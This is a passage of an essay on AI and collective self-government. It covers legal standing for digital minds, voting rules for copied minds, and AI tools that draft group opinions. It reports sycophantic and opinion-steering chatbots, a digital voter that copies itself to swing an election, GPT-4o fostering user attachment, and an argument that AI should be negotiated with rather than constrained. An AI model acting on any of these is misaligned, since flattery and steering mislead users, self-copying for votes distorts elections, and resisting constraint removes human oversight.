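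### What people and legislatures say about AI's standing

Surveys have found substantial minority support for giving sentient AI some legal standing. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults about AI that could feel pleasure or pain. About a third would grant it legal personhood, or standing to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases. This was the lowest share among the nine groups in the survey, which also included corporations, animals and people living in the far future.

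*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports that in 2023, 38 per cent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it, and one in five thought some AI systems were already sentient. Support for rights and support for a ban are compatible, since someone may want to avoid creating sentient AI because it would have rights.

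*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. In both groups, more people supported than opposed welfare protections for AI with subjective experience, but support was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Most respondents have never thought about such AI in detail, so their answers may depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Support for welfare protections or a right to sue does not imply support for a right to vote.

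Several American states have legislated against AI personhood. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or running companies.

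Idaho's law leaves open the possibility that AI could matter morally. It also denies personhood to animals, and Idaho still punishes cruelty to them. The Ohio bill, by contrast, makes a claim about whether AI can feel, and passing the bill would not make that claim true.

Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, a gesture with no clear legal effect. In the same year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, but by 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. If the right to vote depends on being subject to the law as a legal person, laws like Idaho's also remove any claim an AI might have to a vote. Existing voters, through their representatives, would then have set the boundary of the electorate in their own favour.

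### One voter and 250 copies

Suppose the town does admit a digital mind as a voter. Of the 1,000 human voters, 600 oppose a new measure and 400 support it. The digital voter also supports it and makes 250 copies of itself before the vote. If each copy has a vote, there are 251 digital votes and the measure passes by 651 to 600. If all of them share one vote, it fails by 401 to 600.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Parents also create voters, but a child takes about eighteen years to reach voting age and may disagree with them. The table gives some possible rules, including a version of Goldstein and Salib's suggestion that AIs should share a capped fraction of the total vote.

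| Rule | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each copy | Passes 651 to 600 | Whoever can pay for the most computing power can win |
| One vote for the original and all its copies | Fails 401 to 600 | Copies that later disagree still share a vote |
| Digital votes capped at 10 per cent of the total | Fails by about 511 to 600 | Every digital voter loses influence when one of them makes copies |
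| Copies must wait some years to vote | Fails 401 to 600 for now | Adult minds live under laws they had no part in making |
| Nobody may make copies without a licence | Fails 401 to 600 if officials refuse one | Officials help to choose the future electorate |

The first rule would start a race to make copies. The measure's opponents could find a digital ally of their own, and the result would depend on which side had more computers. The 250 copies all vote the same way, but Goodin expects people unaffected by a decision to vote more or less at random, so his broad electorate does not face this danger from ordinary voters. If 250 such people joined the 1,000 human voters, about 125 would vote each way, and the opponents would keep their lead of about 200.

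Copies could fairly reply that a married couple who agree about everything still get two votes. Each spouse has a vote because the law affects each of their lives and either could change their mind. The same may be true of the copies a few years after they separate. If 100 of the 251 take different jobs, make different friends and turn against the measure, the other 151 could still outvote them and cast the shared vote in its favour. The 100 would then have their only vote counted for a measure they oppose. Giving each copy a fraction of the vote would record the disagreement, but each would have only about one 250th of a human's influence.

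Splitting one vote among copies also makes a digital voter vulnerable to anyone who can copy her. A political opponent could steal a digital resident's files, run 250 copies and leave her with 1/251 of her vote. The town could give the whole vote back to the original, but if someone restarts two copies from the same saved state, neither has a better claim to be the original.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies may share rights and responsibilities, for instance over their reputation or intellectual property. They point out that the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and that two copies could be more alike than someone's younger and older selves. They do not extend this to a shared vote. The comparison supports a shared vote best when the copies have only just separated, and less well after years of different experiences.

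A combination may therefore work better than any single rule in the table. New copies could share a vote at first and get their own after some years of independent life, with a limit on how many copies anyone may make. Waiting periods would be hard to set, because a mind that ran ten times as fast as a human brain would experience fifty years during a five-year wait. Enforcing the limit would require inspecting private computers, which Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to be able to do anyway. The limit would also only slow the growth in digital voters. If 50 copies a year gained the vote and none were deleted, digital voters would equal the 1,000 humans in twenty years.

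### When there is no single number of voters

Copies can at least be counted, but it may be unclear how many voters some other digital minds amount to. They might merge for a day's work and separate in the evening, or share memories while keeping their own thoughts. A digital system in the town might run twelve trains of thought at once, which draw on three separate stores of memory and all pursue one set of aims. Suppose the humans vote 500 against a measure and 490 in favour, with ten abstaining, and the system is in favour. The measure passes by 502 to 500 if the system counts as twelve voters, but fails if it counts as three or one.

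Each count can be defended. Twelve trains of thought might mean twelve beings that can suffer. Each store of memory has its own past, and many philosophers connect being the same person over time with memory. A single set of aims makes the system behave like one party in any negotiation. Even a complete understanding of how the system works might not show which count is right. "We" would then be unstable in the strict sense, because equally fair ways of counting the group would give opposite results.

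*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's proposals more broadly, comparing them to an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic categories will not survive an intelligence explosion. Bostrom and Shulman partly allow for this by treating the quantity of conscious experience as a matter of degree, which can depend on the number of copies, their speed and how often an experience repeats. But an election has to count whole voters or have an agreed way to assign fractional votes.

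The town could avoid counting minds by registering votes, much as a company registers shares. Each digital system would receive a fixed number of votes when it joined and keep that number if it split or merged. This procedure would work, but it would give up the idea that each vote represents one person. If ten systems with one vote each merged, the merged system would hold ten votes, and a human neighbour could reasonably ask why she had only one.

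### The case for a human "we"

Some defenders of a human "we" think AI should never be a candidate for membership. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), writes that "robots should not be described as persons, nor given legal nor moral responsibility". People own robots and decide what they are like, so in her view the responsibility belongs to their owners and makers. She has also argued against building AI to which people would owe anything. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a person". He fears that systems that merely seem conscious will lead people to campaign for "AI rights, model welfare and even AI citizenship".

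These arguments concern what people should build, and they would not settle what to do about a conscious digital mind that already existed. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity without assuming that other beings lack minds. In *The Human Prejudice*, he imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that it would be best to remove humanity. He thought the only question left for people would be which side they were on. Peter Singer replied that people also ask this in wars and ethnic conflicts, to silence anyone who questions their own side.

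Loyalty to other humans seems a poor reason for ignoring another being's suffering but a better one for keeping control of a shared government. If AI took over most work, votes might be the main power people had left, and copies of digital minds could outvote them within one election. Extending the vote to women and workers did not pose that danger, because they already lived under the laws and nobody could manufacture more of them at will. This argument supports limits on digital votes, but it does not show that digital minds should have no representation.

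### The case for a wider one

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) want people to prepare for AI that becomes an independent subject. They compare its development to a childhood in which the parents gradually give up control, until the AI "will be negotiated with rather than constrained". They give both moral and safety reasons. They quote the warning that "unjust repression often leads to revolution", and fear that trying to control such an AI forever could provoke the conflict that control was meant to prevent.

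One definition of a subject uses six criteria: it acts for reasons towards its own goals, understands that others have beliefs and intentions, is aware of itself, thinks independently and develops its own norms, has an inner continuity, and knows its own mental states directly.

Outside observers cannot verify the last of these, so they would rely on indirect signs, such as how an AI handles moral problems it did not meet in training. They would give the AI more rights as these signs became clearer. An AI designed to agree with its makers could show many of the same signs, so the evidence would be more reliable if several differently trained systems showed them.

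Groups can negotiate without sharing an electorate, as France and Germany do when they make treaties. Miller says that people can fix a badly drawn boundary by changing who can vote, what territory a body governs or which subjects it decides. Digital minds might therefore govern their own affairs, such as the rules for merging and copying, and bargain with the town over electricity and land. This would protect the humans from being outvoted while recognising that digital minds have interests of their own.

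The arrangement would work less well if the two groups' lives were closely connected. Miller thinks people whose basic interests depend on one another have a strong reason to share a political unit, and this would probably apply to digital minds that ran the town's clinics and schools. Bargaining also favours the stronger side. Early digital minds, which humans could switch off, might get very little from it, while later ones might dictate terms. Humans who expect to become the weaker side therefore have a selfish reason to set fair rules while they are still stronger.

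## How AI changes what a group takes itself to want

Once the town has settled who may vote, its members still need to combine their opinions into a view they can act on together and explain to one another. Counting votes does not always produce such a view, even if each voter's opinions are consistent.

### What makes many people one agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group can count as an agent in its own right. The difficulty arises even in a council of three. Suppose the councillors all accept that the town should build a reservoir if and only if it needs one and can afford it.

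| | Does the town need it? | Can the town afford it? | Should the town build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each councillor's views are consistent. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee a consistent result if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each voter, gives all voters the same weight and treats all questions the same way.

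If the council voted on the two reasons and let those votes decide, it would build a reservoir that two of its three members oppose. If it voted only on the reservoir, it would reject the project without a reason that most members believe. List and Pettit think a group can be an agent if it has some way of keeping its judgements consistent over time, so that others can hold it to what it said before. Its members must then sometimes stand by a view that most of them do not hold.

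An AI that drafted the council's statement would face the same choice. It could accurately report that most councillors think the town needs the reservoir and can afford it, or that most councillors oppose building it. Residents would get opposite impressions from the two reports.

Most members of a nation never meet. Benedict Anderson argued in *Imagined Communities* (1983) that print helped these strangers think of themselves as a nation. Once publishers had sold to most of the people who read Latin, they turned to books in everyday languages. People whose dialects made conversation difficult could then read the same text. Later, anyone who opened a newspaper knew that thousands of others were reading the same pages. Unlike a newspaper, an AI system can ask everyone who uses it what they think and write a statement on their behalf.

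### A machine that writes the group's opinion

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system of this kind that they had built at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In a typical session, about five people each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the best drafts. The participants then ranked those drafts themselves, criticised the winner in writing and ranked revised versions.

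The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with statements by a group member, whom the researchers had trained as a mediator and offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so this narrow win does not show how the machine would compare with professional mediators.

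The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the proportion of groups in complete agreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. However, people converged to a similar extent in the rounds that a human mediator won. Most of the effect may therefore come from having someone draft a common statement, and AI's main contribution may be to make this quick and cheap.

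The machine's statements can give a minority view more than its share of weight and still leave fewer people holding it. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group held the minority view, and an analysis of the wording found that the first statements gave that view the same weight. After the critiques, its weight rose to 36 per cent. Even so, the majority gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority gained them in 20 to 26 per cent.

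The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Over three weeks, all the groups used the machine to discuss the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But since every group used the machine, nobody can tell whether the same people would have shifted the same way by talking to one another. The assembly also left out the expert evidence that assemblies normally hear.

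### From five people to a thousand

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to extend the method, using an imaginary community of 1,000 residents, the same size as the town. The residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine finds common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents can check the statement from their own table, which is much easier than checking whether one text fairly combines 1,000 opinions or includes some that nobody expressed.

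Working in stages can also distort the result. If each stage followed the majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters) could determine the final statement. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight than this, but who sits together could still affect what the town appears to think. The town could check for this by seating everyone differently and running the process again.

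Some people may also stay away from deliberations run with AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which people were less willing to join one, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A statement about whether to let an AI run the budget might then come mainly from residents who already trust AI.

Another obstacle to participation is the time it takes to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, but the representatives might reach an agreement that none of the residents they represent had considered. That agreement would only be a prediction of what the residents would accept, so they would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

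Scholars also disagree about whether a mediator should seek agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. In reply to a similar worry, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues say that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is a good reply when the statement does describe a disagreement, but a system that selects for endorsement may favour vague wording that lets both sides think they have won.

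### Opinions that depend on the way of asking

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud doubt that a group has a single will for any machine to find. They argue that the way people are asked for an opinion helps to form it. A poll makes people choose between answers that someone else wrote, often on subjects they have not considered. A secret ballot, which protects voters from pressure, can give a different result from a public one, which makes them answer to their neighbours, and neither result is obviously the group's real will.

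The counting rule can also change the result, even when everyone's preferences are settled. In one example, seven people rank three options. Four prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and one prefers C to B to A. If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. If each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, B beats A by nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, so it would be misleading to say simply that the group wants A.

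Konya, Turan and colleagues are much more confident in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). They claim that researchers can detect "the will of humanity" and use it to guide governments and powerful AI. They define this will as the set of every person's considered judgements about all possible futures, and propose storing it in a table with a row for each person. But they admit that turning this table into a decision requires a rule for combining the rows, and they do not say which rule is right. Without that rule, the table would record what individuals want without establishing what they want as a group.

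Revel and Pénigaud would still use AI to collect people's opinions in their own words, prompt them to reflect, and summarise where they agree and differ. They compare the summary to a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing a route. They warn against using it to make binding decisions or to justify decisions officials have already made, and against uses that gradually take power away from people.

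One of their reasons is that voters can understand a count of ballots, whereas nobody can easily check that a language model has treated every contribution equally. A model can also produce a plausible defence of any summary but, unlike an elected official, isn't answerable for it. And if people believed the system was wiser than they were, they might stop contesting its account of them.

They also compare AI summaries with citizens' assemblies, whose members get to know one another over months and take joint responsibility for their proposals. They think people who submit opinions separately to an AI do not become a collective agent in this way and have not decided anything together, even if the resulting text describes their opinions very well.

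These arguments are strong reasons not to give the summary legal force. They offer less protection against a council that calls the summary advisory but always follows it. Residents would be safer if the council had to publish its own reasons and sometimes had to defend departing from the summary.

### Whether the losers accept the result

A group can act as one only if people who lose a decision generally still accept it, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent. They had 181 people in the United States vote on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. An AI had already interviewed about half of them by voice for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions.

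Before learning the result, some participants explored a chart of the people interviewed. It showed each person as a cartoon figure, placed according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. These participants had to open the profiles of a likely opponent, a likely supporter and someone in between, and could listen to recordings of those interviewees describing their experiences. The other participants voted and went straight to the result.

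The researchers then showed everyone a staged decision that went against their vote. They had selected the profiles to match, so supporters of the higher wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse.

Among people who had not been interviewed, those who used the chart reported more trust in the outcome (by 0.71 standard deviations) and a better understanding of the decision (by 0.77) than those who did not. They also saw other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect. There was weaker evidence that they were more willing to comply, and they were no more eager to talk to the other participants. They said they had learned a lot and that their views had shifted slightly, but the survey found no meaningful change in their support for the policies.

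People who had given an interview felt more heard, but the chart raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they may have reacted more strongly to losing because they had been more involved in the process.

It seems healthy for people to respect a decision they still disagree with because they have heard from the other side, but the participants came to trust a result that the researchers had invented. In follow-up interviews, some said they had suspected that the percentages were not real, but had believed in the profiles after hearing their own recording among them. The recordings were genuine, but the selection was misleading. A dishonest council could use the same chart to get people to accept a rigged vote. The losing side's trust is good evidence of a fair process only if they would trust an unfair one less, which this experiment did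 not test.

### Who supplied the "public" in public input

AI companies have also asked the public how their systems should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's existing "constitution", a written list of principles, and kept the rest of the training the same.

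The researchers made many of the decisions that shaped this public. They matched the participants to the American population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company could not supply that data. They excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data, though the people excluded will also live with the technology. The researchers wrote 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles. Participants contributed 1,127 more. After removing duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, the researchers were left with 275.

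They counted some proposals as irrelevant because a model could not carry them out, including one that AI should report illegal activity. This made sense for training a chatbot, but it also removed from the record an opinion about what AI ought to do.

A formula then selected the rules. Software sorted voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, estimated the proportion of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two proportions. A statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81. One with 99 per cent in one group and 70 per cent in the other scores 0.69, below the cut-off of about 0.72. Multiplying the proportions protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also limits the list to what Americans agree on. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They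 left the model to resolve conflicts between rules.

The participants still influenced the result. Only about half the concepts in their constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution scored lower for social bias in all nine categories tested than the model trained on Anthropic's, and was about equally capable. The public supplied much of the content, but the researchers decided who counted as the public, which statements to include and how much agreement was enough. Huang and colleagues listed these choices and published the votes, so others can test how a different cut-off for agreement would have changed the constitution.

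### Shared assistants and flattering ones

People also infer what their group thinks from what others write, without any organised consultation. If many of them write with the same AI, they may sound more alike than they are. Doshi and Hauser, in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from an AI. Readers rated the assisted stories more highly, but those stories were more similar to one another.

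The similarity may come mostly from the text that AI supplies. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He found that people's essays became more alike when they wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they used one without that training. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found that an assistant made Indian participants' writing more like that of Americans.

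These experiments measured writing, and two people can hold different views while using the same phrases. But the biased writing assistants that Jakesch and others tested moved users' opinions towards the AI's position. If that effect lasted and millions of people used assistants with the same bias, their views would converge too. Even if people's views didn't change, a council that read 1,000 letters polished by one assistant might conclude that the town was more united than it was.

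An AI that agrees with each user could have the opposite effect. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports that short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them made those attitudes less so.

Suppose half the town rates the AI budget 40 out of 100 and the other half rates it 60. A shared adviser that moved everyone halfway towards 70 would leave the two halves at 55 and 65. Personal advisers that pushed each half ten points further from the middle would leave them at 30 and 70. In the first case, residents could agree more easily, but the adviser would have chosen what they agreed on. In the second, they would keep their differences and might no longer be able to act as one town. The same product could do both, for instance by giving everyone's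 letters the same style while telling each writer that they are right.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

AI can also create a new group. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and circulated petitions. Some said they had lost a friend, and others said the new model was worse for their work. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. When it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it said only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people.

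Most of these users had known the model through private conversations and had no reason to think of themselves as a group until they lost access to it. When they found that strangers felt the same way, they used a common name and made a joint demand, which was enough for a limited collective identity. They had no agreed procedure for settling what the group wanted, so by List and Pettit's standard the group was hardly an agent.

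Customers have organised over lost products before. Coca-Cola brought back its original recipe in 1985, less than three months after replacing it. But a chatbot can help to produce the attachment by the way it talks to people. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. A user could also ask the model to help write the petition to save it. The protesters' wish was real, but it was also an endogenous preference, meaning that the product had helped to form it. It still deserves to be taken seriously, as would someone's affection for a friend who had charmed them. But the size of the protest is poor evidence that the model had been good for its users.

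### How to assess a change in a group

As with an individual, assessing how a group has changed requires a record from before AI began to advise it or mediate between its members. The record should keep the minority's opinions in their own words, because a later summary may omit or soften them. If the number of townspeople opposing a reservoir falls from 300 to 100, the original statements would help show whether the other 200 had their objections answered or stopped raising them.

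A set of statements can preserve more of a group's differing views than a single consensus statement can. Revel and Pénigaud describe Generative Social Choice, a method that produces several statements and aims to ensure that any large enough group with a shared view gets one of its own. Among 1,000 residents, a group would need 200 people if the method produced five statements, or 100 if it produced ten. The smallest minorities would still depend on the original record to preserve their views.

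The town could then ask residents about the reservoir in several ways: a secret ballot, a discussion with a human mediator, and summaries by two AI systems from different companies. It should assign residents to these methods at random. If all of them show about 60 per cent support, the figure probably does not depend on any one method. If support ranges from 35 to 70 per cent, the council should not announce that the town wants the reservoir. One of the AI systems might be biased, or residents might have no settled view until a particular method helps them form one. Asking again some months later would help, since the opinions people form in a single conversation with an AI mostly fade.

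Members should also be able to say whether they recognise a statement made in their name. Revel and Pénigaud consider this essential to self-government. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said in two-thirds of rounds that the final group statement expressed their view better than what they had originally written. Yet in 60 per cent of rounds they said their view had not changed. The machine may have put their opinions better than they could, or they may have accepted a well-written text that was close enough to what they thought.

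Approval alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Participants in the Generative Social Choice study liked statements that a model had written in one step about as much as statements from the method designed to represent everyone. A stricter test would mix the group's statement with unlabelled statements written for other groups. If residents endorsed a neighbouring town's statement as readily as their own, their endorsement would show little more than that both were agreeable. Researchers should also report results separately for people who began in the minority. A statement that 90 per cent of residents recognise as their own may have failed if the other 10 per cent are the people whose valley the reservoir would flood.
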